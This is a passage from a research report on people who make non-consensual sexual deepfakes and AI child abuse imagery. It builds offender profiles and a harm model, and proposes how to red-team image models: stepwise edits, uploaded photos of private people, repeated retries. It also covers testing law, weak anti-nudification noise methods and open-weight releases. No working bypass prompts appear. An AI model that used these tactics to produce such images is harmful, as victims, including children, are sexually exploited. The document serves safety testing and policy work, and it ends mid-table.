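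Committed suppliers also seem more persistent than casual offenders. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, the ten most influential named users wrote two-thirds of the comments by named users. All ten had posted at least one item that software flagged as involving a minor, though most flagged comments were about adult celebrities in underage scenarios or people close to their 18th birthday. These users had built up a reputation and a good deal of knowledge, and a small fee or a refused request would not be enough to deter them.

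Unlike casual offenders, who can keep their images to themselves, suppliers have to let people find the files and videos they offer. Medeiros told the University of Florida that the users' openness about sharing tools and images was one of the reasons for doing the study. Suppliers can still be hard to identify, because a 4chan educator can teach hundreds of readers without ever using a name.

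## A threat model built from the evidence on offenders

The surveys, interviews and forum studies suggest seven profiles of offender. The profiles describe conduct more than types of person, and one person can fit several. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, mostly of invented characters. Three disclosed that they had made synthetic NCII, and one of them was both a hobbyist and a tool supplier. This person had used face-swapping software to put real people's faces onto nude images, and had also trained a likeness adapter for a paying client from a folder of photos of a stranger, but never asked what the client did with it.

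| Profile | Aim | Skill | Persistence | Usual target | Audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious experimenter | To see what the tool can do | Almost none | Low | Anyone whose photo is at hand | Nobody, or a few friends | Fair: surveys and interviews agree, but curiosity is an easy motive to admit |
| Member of a joking peer group | Laughs and approval | Almost none | Low, unless friends keep encouraging it | Friends, classmates | A group chat | Fair for adults, thin for pupils |
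| Hostile ex-partner | To humiliate, punish or control | Low | High while the anger lasts | One person | The victim's family, colleagues and friends | Fair: offenders, victims and frontline workers give similar accounts |
| Extorter | Money | Low to moderate | High while it pays | People met online, including teenagers | The victim, then the victim's contacts | Weak: almost all from victims |
| Forum hobbyist | Sexual interest, technical challenge, status | Moderate to high | High | Celebrities, acquaintances | A forum, or nobody | Good on public posts, poor on the people behind them |
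| Tool supplier | Money, status, dislike of restrictions | Moderate to high, but none for promoters | High, except for most promoters | Often nobody in particular | Customers and readers | Good on files and posts, poor on app operators |
| Person seeking child sexual abuse material | Sexual interest in children, sometimes money | Varies | Often high | Children they know, past victims, invented children | Nobody, or closed groups | Fair on offending in general, thin on AI |

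The persistence column has the weakest evidence. Researchers have counted repeat offences on Grok and on forums, but nobody has recorded which kinds of offenders give up when they meet an obstacle, so most of the entries are inferred from offenders' motives.

The motives behind the first two profiles call for slightly different defences. Almost any picture will satisfy a curious experimenter, so a tool that draws invented adults but refuses photos of real people might be enough. A joker needs a particular friend's face, so that tool probably wouldn't satisfy them.

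A hostile ex-partner may make only one image, but it may be the most harmful in the table because it goes to the people whose opinion the victim cares about most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists abuse by intimate partners among the uses of sexual deepfakes and notes that it disproportionately affects women. Some of this abuse needs no image. In *Sexualized deepfake abuse*, eight of the fifteen victims said that somebody had threatened to create one. Such a threat is believable once everybody knows the tools exist, whatever any single developer does.

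Extorters can also manage without AI. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), cites an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion of minors. Among the reports that made the offender's tactics clear, 11% involved fabricated images of the child. The rest presumably relied on real pictures or on bluff. Extorters who do use fakes can spread the time a difficult setup takes over many victims. A four-hour setup used to threaten 200 people works out to 72 seconds per victim.

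Difficulty may be part of the appeal for a forum hobbyist. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed enjoyed the technical challenge, and one compared it to a quest. Most of them did not disclose making NCII, but the hobbyists who do make it use the same software and probably enjoy it for similar reasons.

Hobbyists target different people on different forums. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues followed, software labelled 6,098 comments as requests about celebrities and only 190 as requests about people the commenter knew in real life. On the 4chan board for adult requests, most targets appeared not to be celebrities.

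The table has no separate row for people who make images only for private sexual use, because they range from someone who tries it once to someone who does it every night. One such user had the skill of a hobbyist. An interviewee told Mink and colleagues about a friend who had retrained a model on photos of people he knew, and explained it as the next best thing to being with a crush.

Some people who could supply a tool choose not to. The builder of another AI image service said that undressing people was the feature users requested most, but refused to offer it and did not let users upload photos.

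### People seeking child sexual abuse material

A pupil who nudifies a classmate legally creates child sexual abuse material, but belongs in the peer-group profile. The last profile is for people, mainly adults, who want sexual images of children because they are children.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 380% increase in 2024 in reports to the Internet Watch Foundation that contained actionable AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, about users who had tried to generate this material from prompts or uploaded images. Neither figure measures the number of offenders, because one person can cause many reports and a hotline is unlikely to hear of somebody who runs a model offline. But the 30,000 reports suggest that many of these users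 are not technically careful, since they presumably made their attempts on services that could monitor their activity.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two ways in which AI might draw people into offending. Some heavy users of legal pornography look for increasingly extreme material, and a tool with few restrictions lets them cross into images of children. Others have had a sexual interest in children for years but have held back on moral grounds or from fear of the law, and they may see AI images as a safe outlet. In a British survey the review cites, 40% of adults thought such images were legal or weren't sure.

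The evidence for both routes comes mostly from studies of people who used photographs and videos of real abuse. In those studies, people who used the material more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children. This doesn't prove that the material led them to seek contact, since a stronger interest could explain both the use and the contact. The second route suggests that "often high" persistence has exceptions, because someone holding back partly out of fear may stop if they are refused and told plainly that the request is a crime.

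These offenders also often know the child. *Youth produced images are the majority of child sexual abuse material* (2026), a study that is not specific to AI, found that 59% of adult perpetrators were offline acquaintances of the victim. It sorts offenders into five groups. Adult producers take the pictures themselves, two groups of adults coerce or groom children into taking them, juvenile coercers pressure other young people, and juvenile betrayers misuse pictures taken or exchanged voluntarily. Offenders in most of these groups depend on an image that the child made. A nudify tool removes that dependence because an acquaintance can usually find an ordinary photo of the child. The offender can then use the fake image to demand real ones.

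### Expected harm as a sum over groups

A developer can't give every profile equal attention, so it helps to write down what makes one matter more than another. The expected harm in a year is

*H* = Σ *Nᵢ* × *tᵢ* × *sᵢ*(*fᵢ*) × *hᵢ*

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups, and for each group *i*:

- *Nᵢ* is the number of people in the group.
- *tᵢ* is the share of them who try to get an image during the year, including those who give up at the first obstacle.
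- *fᵢ* is the friction they meet on the easiest route they know about.
- *sᵢ*(*fᵢ*) is the share of those who try that succeed at that level of friction. It falls as *fᵢ* rises.
- *hᵢ* is the mean harm per success, where a success is one person who gets at least one image. It covers everything that person makes and shares during the year.

Different defences act on different terms. A campaign that persuades people not to make sexual images without consent lowers *t*, a safeguard on a tool raises *f*, and fast removal of a shared image lowers *h*. Surveys roughly estimate *N* × *t* × *s*, the number of people who succeed, but they don't separate the three. Developers would most like to know how steeply *s* falls as friction rises, but nobody has measured this. There is also no agreed unit for *h*, though many decisions require only a relative judgment, such as that one group's successes are,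 say, five times as harmful as another's.

A developer's safeguard on one model adds friction to only one route. By definition, *f* doesn't change if people know of another route that was already just as easy.

Suppliers matter mainly because they lower friction for everyone else. If a new tool lowers a group's friction from *f* to *f′*, it adds *N* × *t* × [*s*(*f′*) − *s*(*f*)] × *h* to the harm that group does, even if the supplier never makes an image of anybody.

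Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people would make synthetic NCII if it took one click. If a new safeguard raises the work to an evening of setup and 9,500 of them drop out, the number of offenders falls by 95%.

Then one of the remaining 500 builds an easy-to-use tool from what they have learned and posts the link. The tool brings back 2,000 of the people who had dropped out. The others never hear of it, don't trust it or don't want to pay. There are now 2,500 offenders, so the reduction from the safeguard has fallen from 95% to 75%.

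That one supplier accounts for 80% of the remaining offenders. The supplier would count as one offender in 2,500, but stopping them before they published would have prevented as many people from offending as deterring 2,000 users individually.

The last column of the table allows for the possibility that the 500 persistent people do more harm each.

| Situation | Offenders | Harm if everyone does 1 unit | Harm if the persistent 500 do 10 units each |
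|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| An evening of setup | 500 | 500 (down 95%) | 5,000 (down 66%) |
| An evening of setup, plus one published tool | 2,500 | 2,500 (down 75%) | 7,000 (down 52%) |

### What other crimes suggest about friction

Criminologists have studied obstacles of this kind for half a century under the name "situational crime prevention". Ronald Clarke, who developed the approach with colleagues at the British Home Office, argued that crime depends on opportunity as well as on the character of criminals. Making a particular offence harder, riskier or less rewarding can therefore prevent some crime.

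In a well-known example, West Germany began in 1980 to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. The aim was road safety, but anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now risked being stopped unless they had a helmet with them. Recorded motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, even though a helmet is cheap and easy to carry. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, so most of the deterred thieves did not steal cars instead.

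Steering locks had a more mixed result. West Germany required them on all cars in the 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. Thefts of new cars fell there too, but thieves took more of the older ones. The British result is an uncomfortable precedent for image models, because a safeguard on a new model does nothing about the old ones that people have already downloaded, which, unlike old cars, won't eventually be scrapped.

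In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the comparisons they examined, and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the measure covered, in 27%. When crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction where the measure applied.

These results are good evidence that blocked offenders don't always find another way. But they come mostly from burglary, theft and similar crimes, where switching targets usually means travelling, learning a new method or taking a new risk. Someone refused by one website can open another in a few seconds. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 26% figure to synthetic NCII, where displacement could easily be more common.

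Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply related theories to sexual offending. One, Michael Seto's motivation-facilitation model, separates what a person wants from what makes acting on it easier, such as alcohol, access to a victim or a lack of supervision. Another, lawless space theory, holds that people are more likely to behave in sexually harmful ways online where they expect no one to enforce rules. On either theory, an anonymous tool that works offline itself creates an opportunity to offend. The theories also suggest that visible enforcement might deter people even when a safeguard is technically weak.

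### Do a few skilled people do most of the harm?

This threat model gives a lot of weight to casual offenders. One objection is that skilled offenders, though rare, may each do so much more harm that the number of casual ones hardly matters.

In the invented example, the 9,500 casual offenders outnumber the 500 persistent ones by 19 to one, so each persistent offender would have to do 19 times as much harm as a casual one for the two groups to do equal harm. That is quite possible, given how many more images the busiest Grok users made than the rest.

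The number of images an offender makes and his technical skill are both poor measures of the harm he does. A hobbyist's thousandth fake of an actress probably does less damage than one fake of a man's ex-partner that he sends to her daughter. An image is often so harmful because the offender knows the victim, knows whom to send it to and wants to hurt her, none of which takes technical skill. Extorters may not need much technical skill either.

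The objection is much stronger when it concerns suppliers, because people with no skills of their own can rely on theirs. Skilled offenders also limit what any one defence can do. Mink and colleagues warn that removing nudify tools will work less well against people as skilled as their interviewees, eight of whom worked in the tech industry. They suggest working through the communities these people belong to instead. One moderator tightened a community's rules against synthetic NCII after being interviewed. This is encouraging, but nobody has tested whether such rules change what members do in private.

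### Do offenders learn?

People who drop out today may come back next year with better skills. A moderator of one large community for sexual AI content told Mink and colleagues that some members know nothing when they join and come to learn how to generate pornography. Another interviewee had learned some Python and how to use the programming site GitHub. These communities had rules against synthetic NCII, but the skills people learn there can also be used to make it.

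Safeguards can even prompt people to start learning. Some interviewees said a safety filter first made them curious, and one, annoyed by ChatGPT's filters, went looking for communities that used less restricted models. Friction has benefits, but it also sends a few people to places where they acquire skills and may meet offenders.

How much this matters depends on how quickly people learn. If 2% of the 9,500 who dropped out learn enough each year to overcome the obstacle, about 910 will have returned after five years, and the safeguard will still have cut the number of offenders by 86%. The rate would have to be nearly 5% a year for learning to bring back as many people in five years as the published tool did at once.

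Nobody knows how many people give up when a filter blocks them. The people in this study had stayed with the hobby, often for hours a day, so we can't use it to estimate how many others gave up. The 4chan figures have the same gap because they cover people who became creators. For now, the more plausible danger is that one person learns how to get past the filters and others then don't have to learn.

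### Are casual offenders a product of easy tools?

The typical offender today has little technical skill because making fakes now requires little. Someone studying offenders in 2017, when it still took expertise, would have found programmers and keen amateurs, and might have concluded that only technically gifted people commit this crime.

This objection is correct, so the profiles will go out of date. Whether an offender counts as "casual" depends on the tools available. If every tool took an evening to set up, the casual offenders would disappear from the data and the remaining ones would look determined and skilled.

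In the example, the safeguard stops 9,500 people. Persistent people make up 5% of offenders before the safeguard and all of them afterwards, until somebody publishes the tool. A developer who looked just at the attempts that still succeeded would see only determined attackers, and might conclude that the safeguard was pointless. To see its effect, the developer would need to know how many people had tried before it was added.

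Change in the other direction is more worrying. An AI assistant that installs and configures software for its user could reduce an evening of setup to a click again, even if nobody has built a nudify tool. Developers should therefore measure *s*(*f*) again whenever the tools change.

### When to plan for a skilled attacker

The casual offender is the better starting point for many decisions, including what a tool does by default, whether it accepts a photo of a stranger, and how it responds to a plain request. But in some situations a developer should still assume a skilled and patient offender.

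When a single success is easy to copy, as with a prompt that defeats a filter, the filter's strength depends on the best attacker who is willing to share. Some people who share are professionals. One interviewee told Mink and colleagues that a member of their community, who now tests a company's AI models for weaknesses, still occasionally shares a method that the others can use for fun. Another interviewee, also a professional tester, had made synthetic NCII of public figures and posted it on social media, supposedly to show that the models were unsafe. The posts gave little or no information beyond the name of the model.

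Developers also need this assumption for decisions they can't reverse. A company can repair a weak filter on its own service the next day, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The risk then depends on what the most capable person will be able to do with the model over the following years and pass on to others.

The attacker may also be running a business. An app operator who builds on someone else's model can spend weeks getting around a restriction and recover the cost from thousands of customers, so a refusal that stops almost every private user may only delay the operator.

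Finally, some harms, most clearly sexual images of real children, are so serious that even a few successes are too many. If *h* is large enough, a group with a small *N* can account for most of the sum, and a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts still lets too many through. A developer may therefore need to plan for a bored teenager when deciding how an editing tool treats holiday photos, and for a determined expert when deciding what the model should be able to generate at all.

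## Testing image models against likely misuse

Published tests of image models typically start with a list of written prompts, and many also test the model against highly skilled users. A bored teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate has far less skill and starts with a photo of her. The tests find real weaknesses, but a model can do well on them and still produce the images most offenders want.

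### How people usually test image models

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, ran a fairly standard test on seven publicly available models. They used 1,184 written prompts meant to produce unsafe images, 500 of them from 4chan. Each model made ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880, and an automatic classifier labelled each image safe or unsafe. A prompt's unsafe score was the share of its ten images labelled unsafe. The prompts covered violence, hate and politics as well as sex, and none included a photo.

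An average score of this kind may not show whether someone who keeps trying will get an unsafe image, which is what matters most to a victim. A model could average 0.1 because every prompt produced one unsafe image in ten, and then anyone who asks for ten images will probably get at least one that is unsafe. It could also average 0.1 because a tenth of the prompts produced only unsafe images and the rest produced none, and then most people will get none however often they repeat their prompt.

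A low score can also mean that the model is bad at following instructions. On one set of long prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 0.28, while Janus Pro, a newer kind of model that handles language and images together, averaged 0.61. Leng and colleagues also tested 50 of the 4chan prompts and found that Stable Diffusion garbled 80% of the images. It still garbled 75.5% when they replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, so the offensive words weren't the main cause. The classifier labelled nearly all the garbled images safe. A test should therefore count refusals and garbled images separately, because a model that seems safe only because it garbles images will lose that protection as soon as it improves.

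Leng and colleagues switched off external filters for their main test to measure the models themselves. That makes sense for a downloadable model, since users can switch the filters off too. A test of a website or chatbot should cover everything between the user and the image, including any checks on the request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture.

Other tests use a program to search for inputs that defeat a filter. The program submits a prompt, records whether the filter blocks it, rewrites it and tries again, sometimes thousands of times. The result is usually an attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many tries the program gets and what counts as a success. One paper might count any nude figure and another only a recognisable picture of a particular person, so the same rate could mean different things in each.

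Developers publish some test results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's September 2025 card for its video generator Sora 2 gives separate figures for sexual content with and without a real person's likeness. When testers wrote prompts to get past the safeguards, the system stopped about 98% of unsafe videos with a likeness and 96% of those without. The card also reports how often the system wrongly blocked harmless requests, which is useful because a system could stop every unsafe video by refusing all requests.

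The likenesses in Sora 2 came from people who had recorded themselves for the service and could choose who used their face. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing people, which is probably a stronger safeguard than any filter against a teenager who has a classmate's photo. Because of that restriction, the 98% figure can't be applied to a tool that accepts such photos. The system card's results table has no separate figures for plain requests, repeated tries or edits over several turns.

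### A test that starts from what offenders do

The evidence on offenders suggests five things to test. The table lists only kinds of request. A thorough test would combine them, for instance by uploading a photo and then asking for a series of small edits.

| What the tester does | Whose behaviour it imitates | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a plain request in everyday words | Curious experimenters and people joking with friends | A sexual image of a real person on the first try |
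| Uploads an ordinary photo of someone who isn't famous | Offenders who target classmates, colleagues, friends or ex-partners | A sexual image in which people who know the person would recognise them |
| Asks for small edits over several turns | Some of the people who used Grok on X | A final image that is sexual when compared with the original photo |
| Repeats a refused request | Anyone annoyed enough to press the button again | At least one success within a fixed number of tries |
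| Asks for something sexualised but not nude | People who sexualise others in public | An image that meets a written definition of "sexualised" |

Tests with uploaded photos matter most, because a safeguard that recognises famous names or faces can fail to protect someone who isn't famous, such as a pupil. The tester should also try the same photo with a claim that the user is the person shown or has that person's permission, because some Grok users made such claims and the system could not check them.

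Tests of stepwise edits should compare the last picture with the first, because each change may look minor to a filter that compares each new picture only with the one before it. They should also record the number of turns, since a casual offender may give up before ten turns but probably not before two.

Nudity detectors are of limited use for the last row because they would not flag images of people in leotards, which Grok still produced after X's January limits. People need to check at least a sample of the results against a written definition. Some cases will be hard to judge. For example, a clothing shop may want to let customers see themselves in its swimwear, but the same edit to a stranger's photo could be abusive. The test should therefore include legitimate requests like the shop's, so that the developer can see how much each safeguard hinders ordinary users.

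The scoring should also reflect the harm. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026), which tests ways to protect photos from nudification, measures whether the result is sexualised, whether it looks natural and whether the person is recognisable. These are sensible measures, but a picture shouldn't have to look natural to count as a failure, since obvious fakes do harm too.

A test also needs enough attempts. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the safeguards could still plausibly fail up to 1% of the time. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a year would produce 10,000 of these images.

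### Why the mix of attempts matters

Suppose that a company has to choose between two invented models. Model A gives in to 1% of plain requests and 80% of expert attacks. Model B gives in to 30% of plain requests and 40% of expert attacks. If 95% of all attempts are plain requests, the overall failure rates are:

- Model A: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.95%
- Model B: 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 40% = 30.5%

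A safety team that looked only at expert attacks would choose B, since it fails half as often against them. But about 31% of all attempts would succeed against B, compared with about 5% against A.

The 95% is also invented, but Model A has the lower overall failure rate as long as plain requests make up more than 58% of attempts. Evidence that most offenders have little skill suggests that the true share is well above 58% on a mass-market tool, though it might not be on software that only enthusiasts install.

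Counting attempts also treats every success as equally harmful. If 95% of attempts are plain, each expert success would have to do about 14 times as much harm as an ordinary one for B to be the better choice. That could happen if the experts were extorters with hundreds of victims, but it seems unlikely if they were forum hobbyists.

A company that runs an image service could replace the invented 95% with a real figure by sampling requests from its own records, including refused ones, and sorting them by how much effort the user made. Outsiders usually can't do this because they see only the images that users post. The company should count users as well as requests, because one persistent person can make hundreds of attempts.

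### Twenty tries at one per cent

Many image tools let users retry for free. If a model fails to block 1% of tries, a user who makes 20 independent tries has about an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^20). At model B's 30% failure rate, the chance would reach about 66% after three tries.

"Independent" means that one refusal doesn't change the chance of the next, which is rarely quite true. Suppose the safeguard always fails on 1% of photos, perhaps because of unusual lighting, and never on the rest. The average failure rate per try is still 1%, but repeating the request with the same photo after a refusal never works. A user who learns from each refusal and rewords the request, however, may have more than an 18% chance of succeeding.

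Testers should repeat each request instead of relying on a single try. They could report the share of photos for which the model produces a successful result within one, five and 20 tries. Nobody has measured how many tries a casual offender typically makes, so a single cut-off would be a guess.

A service could make misuse harder without a better filter by locking an account for the day after five refusals. By the same arithmetic, a user with one account would then have about a 5% chance of success that day instead of 18%. This works only if the service recognises that the requests are abusive, and it would do little against someone who opens new accounts.

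### Whose photos can testers use?

A realistic test needs photos of private people, and each time the model fails, it produces a sexual image of one of them. Testers who took strangers' photos from social media would be making synthetic NCII to measure how easily others could make it. Qiwei and colleagues note that machine learning research has a history of using nude images of people, especially women, without consent.

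They generated pictures of 648 clothed adults who don't exist rather than use real people, because the procedure could harm a real person even with their informed consent. The set covers women and men of 27 nationalities in four everyday settings, with three pictures for each combination.

Invented people are the best default for these tests, but they don't cover every case. Everyone in this set is shown at full length in a long-sleeved shirt and jeans, while offenders use selfies, holiday photos and group pictures. Testers also can't use invented faces to check a safeguard that looks for particular people, such as public figures on a list.

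Adult volunteers could fill some of these gaps if the developer paid them, restricted who could see the results, deleted the images promptly and let volunteers withdraw at any time. Using volunteers this way seems defensible for a small test on a company's secure systems. It is much harder to justify for a dataset that researchers plan to publish, because volunteers can't withdraw pictures that strangers have already downloaded.

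In England and Wales, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult is an offence only if the person hasn't consented, so tests that depict consenting or invented adults shouldn't break this law. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing such images or threatening to, but not only making them, though some state laws may go further.

### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Many victims of pupils who use nudify apps are under 18, so testers must not run the most realistic test of this misuse, because if the model failed, it would create child sexual abuse material. Asking the model for an invented child doesn't solve the problem. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says it is already illegal in the UK to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones.

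In November 2025, the Home Office minister Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that UK law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or NCII, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government wanted to let technology companies and child safety charities act as "authorised testers".

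Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the responsible minister create a defence for people authorised to test whether technology can produce prohibited material. The defence can cover indecent images of children and intimate deepfakes of adults, among other things. The minister may attach conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

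That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the Act doesn't protect a tester until the minister has made regulations and authorised that tester. A company that generated illegal images without authorisation, even in good faith, would still be taking a serious risk.

The defence also leaves a gap, because it can cover creating an intimate deepfake but not the new offence of making or supplying a generator of such images. A researcher who retrained a model to test how easily others could turn it into a nudify tool might have to rely on that offence's own defences, such as having acted to prevent crime. Another of those defences is having taken all reasonable steps to stop people using the generator without consent. This gives developers a reason to test, since good test records would be useful evidence of those steps.

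American testers have less protection. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) found that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test models for this material. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own law, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

Legal uncertainty discourages testing. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more of this work if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn has to send some of its work to partners who can legally hold abuse images, and waiting for their feedback slows it down.

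Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption, or safe harbour, for good-faith testers. The Justice Department could also publicly promise not to prosecute them, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. Offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors, which would reduce that risk but could exclude independent researchers. In a New York Times article listed on her Stanford HAI page in January 2026, after the Grok scandal, she was still urging Congress to hold hearings on the idea.

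A court ruling in August 2026 doesn't change much for testers. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), the government accused a software engineer of using Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual images of children who didn't exist, and of sending some to a minor. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing obscene images at home, because it considered itself bound by older Supreme Court decisions on private possession.

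The charges of producing and distributing the images still stand. A tester who generates images is producing them, normally on an employer's computers rather than at home. The case concerned only images of children who don't exist, so it doesn't protect anyone who tests with a real child's photo. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, adds that the constitutional principle behind the ruling has no real counterpart in Britain.

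### What developers can test without making illegal images

Developers can test the parts of a system separately. They can disconnect the image generator and measure which requests the filter lets through. They can also upload pictures of clothed, invented children with harmless requests, such as a change of background, to check whether the system detects that the photo shows a child. A tool that reliably detects children can then refuse to change their clothing or pose at all. These tests can't show what the generator would have produced, and developers should still take legal advice on them.

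Testers can also assess a model indirectly, using only legal pictures, by checking whether it can make images of children and images of nude adults. Mithani reports Thorn's view that a model able to make both should count as able to make sexual images of children.

Filtering a concept, such as images of children, out of the training data may make abuse harder, but a developer shouldn't treat it as proof that a model can't produce abusive images. Early results from a team that includes the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles suggest that a model can still generate a concept after most of its training data is removed. The team automatically filtered out about 94% of the data for a concept, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

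Even where the law allows more direct tests, someone may have to look at the results. Exposure to this material harms content moderators and police officers, and testers face the same risk. Automatic scoring can reduce how much testers see, but people still have to check the scores for errors.

### Can people protect their photos before they post them?

If safeguards on tools fail, people might still be able to protect the photo. Several research groups have tried to do this with adversarial noise, an invisible change to the pixels that is meant to make an editing model fail. Attackers use the same kind of change in adversarial examples.

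Qiwei and colleagues tested four such methods (PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and DiffVax) against nudification. Earlier studies had mostly tested other edits, such as putting a person in front of a new background. DiffVax was trained to protect only the background, which is of little use to someone whose body an offender wants to replace.

The test used inpainting, which changes only a selected area. The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 based on a nudity detector and the amount of exposed skin, with higher scores meaning less nudity. AdvPaint scored best, as long as the offender edited exactly the area the protection was designed for.

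| Area the offender edits | Score with no protection | Score with AdvPaint |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the area that the protection assumed | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Slightly wider | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Wider still | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Widest tested | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Body and surroundings | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The person who protects a photo can't know which area an offender will select. Common editing software also widens and softens the selected area by default to hide the join. An offender may therefore weaken the protection without knowing it exists.

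The other methods did worse. When the edited area matched exactly, PhotoGuard scored 0.33 and DiffusionGuard 0.42, both below the 0.49 for unprotected photos. On average, photos treated with either method came out more sexualised than photos with no protection. DiffVax scored 0.64 with an exact match, but it left clearly visible noise on the photo, and its score fell to about the same level as no protection when the edited area was slightly wider.

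Qiwei and colleagues conclude that this small change breaks every method. This slightly overstates AdvPaint's failure, since it still did much better than no protection when the edited area was only slightly wider. But these scores are averages, and an offender who gets a poor result can try again or use another tool. The researchers tested only one older version of Stable Diffusion, which the four methods were designed to resist. They expect the protection to work less well against the newer and modified models that many nudify services use.

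The paper doesn't test whether the protective noise still works after someone compresses, crops or resizes a photo, but it cites earlier studies in which such changes defeated this kind of protection. Social networks routinely compress and resize uploaded pictures, so the noise might stop working before an offender sees the photo. A screenshot could weaken it further.

Qiwei and colleagues also explain why earlier results looked better. Researchers had often measured how much the protection changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. Two such measures had almost no relationship with the team's nudity-based score (correlations of −0.16 and −0.18, where 0 means none and −1 or 1 a perfect one). If a protected photo produced a nude with different colours and a different background, it would still have scored as a success on the old measures.

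For now, it would be wrong to tell people that invisible noise makes their photos safe to post, though a better method may be developed. Even a reliable method would protect only photos treated before posting, and most people already have years of photos online, many posted by friends, schools and employers.

### Why expert attacks still belong in the test suite

Model A is a good choice only while ordinary users don't learn the methods experts use against it. Suppose an expert posts a working method, and ordinary users who copy it succeed as often as an expert would. If 10% of the plain requests become copies of the method, model A's overall failure rate rises from about 5% to about 12%. If 34% do, it reaches model B's original 31%. Copying on that scale may be plausible, since people on X coached each other on how to word requests.

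Expert tests can find such a method before it spreads. They are also a better guide to what tool suppliers might do. Testing only plain requests would be badly misleading for a model that people can download and strip of its safeguards.

Expert attacks also account for about four-fifths of model A's remaining failures, so they are the obvious thing to work on next. If the developer halved their success rate to 40% without making plain requests more likely to succeed, A's overall failure rate would fall from about 5% to about 3%.

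Expert testers can always make plain requests too. If a company reports that its experts succeeded less often than people who simply asked, the experts probably didn't try plain requests, or the two tests counted success differently. The company should find out which before it publishes either number.

Developers should also use the results of each kind of test to improve the other. Once a way around a filter appears in a public post, the developer should add it to the set of ordinary requests and rerun that set on every new version of the model.

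## Deciding whether and how to release open-weight models

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse requests, log them, ban users and fix weaknesses. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which runs entirely on the user's computer and sends nothing back to the company. If the company later releases a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

A licence that forbids NCII does little, because the developer can't tell who breaks it. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety either, since Grok ran on xAI's servers throughout the scandal. But X was able to restrict Grok in January, which nobody could do to a model that people run on their own computers.

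### Two releases in 2022

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released four months apart. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022 without releasing the weights. It reported filtering sexual images out of the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrity names, checking finished images and suspending suspicious accounts. Outside testers had also tried to break the system. Researchers later got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it to make NCII on a large scale.

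Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 that August, after running a beta test and adding a user agreement and a nudity filter that users could switch off. The training data came from the web and included pornography. It also included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse, according to a 2023 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released a month later, could train the model to reproduce a person's face from three to five photos. Others soon built simple interfaces and retrained versions of the model on pornography. The US clearing house for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though these also cover other misuse, such as AI-written grooming guides.

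The two companies made several different choices, so comparing them can't show how much each choice mattered. The evidence is also uneven, because people share Stable Diffusion models publicly, while only OpenAI could see what DALL-E 2's users asked for. Still, releasing Stable Diffusion's weights probably mattered most. Nobody outside OpenAI could have retrained DALL-E 2 on pornography or on an ex-partner's face without its weights.

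### Which video models people use

Kamachee and colleagues argue that the same thing is now happening with video. They picked the ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face in October 2025, and counted how often each came up in searches for sexual and non-sexual material. They looked at over 50 sites and online groups, but only six Reddit forums, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's models gave usable counts.

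The table shows the four models that the paper describes as disproportionately used for sexual content. Each cell gives the model's share of non-sexual results, then its share of sexual ones.

| Model | Search results on Reddit | Adapted models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
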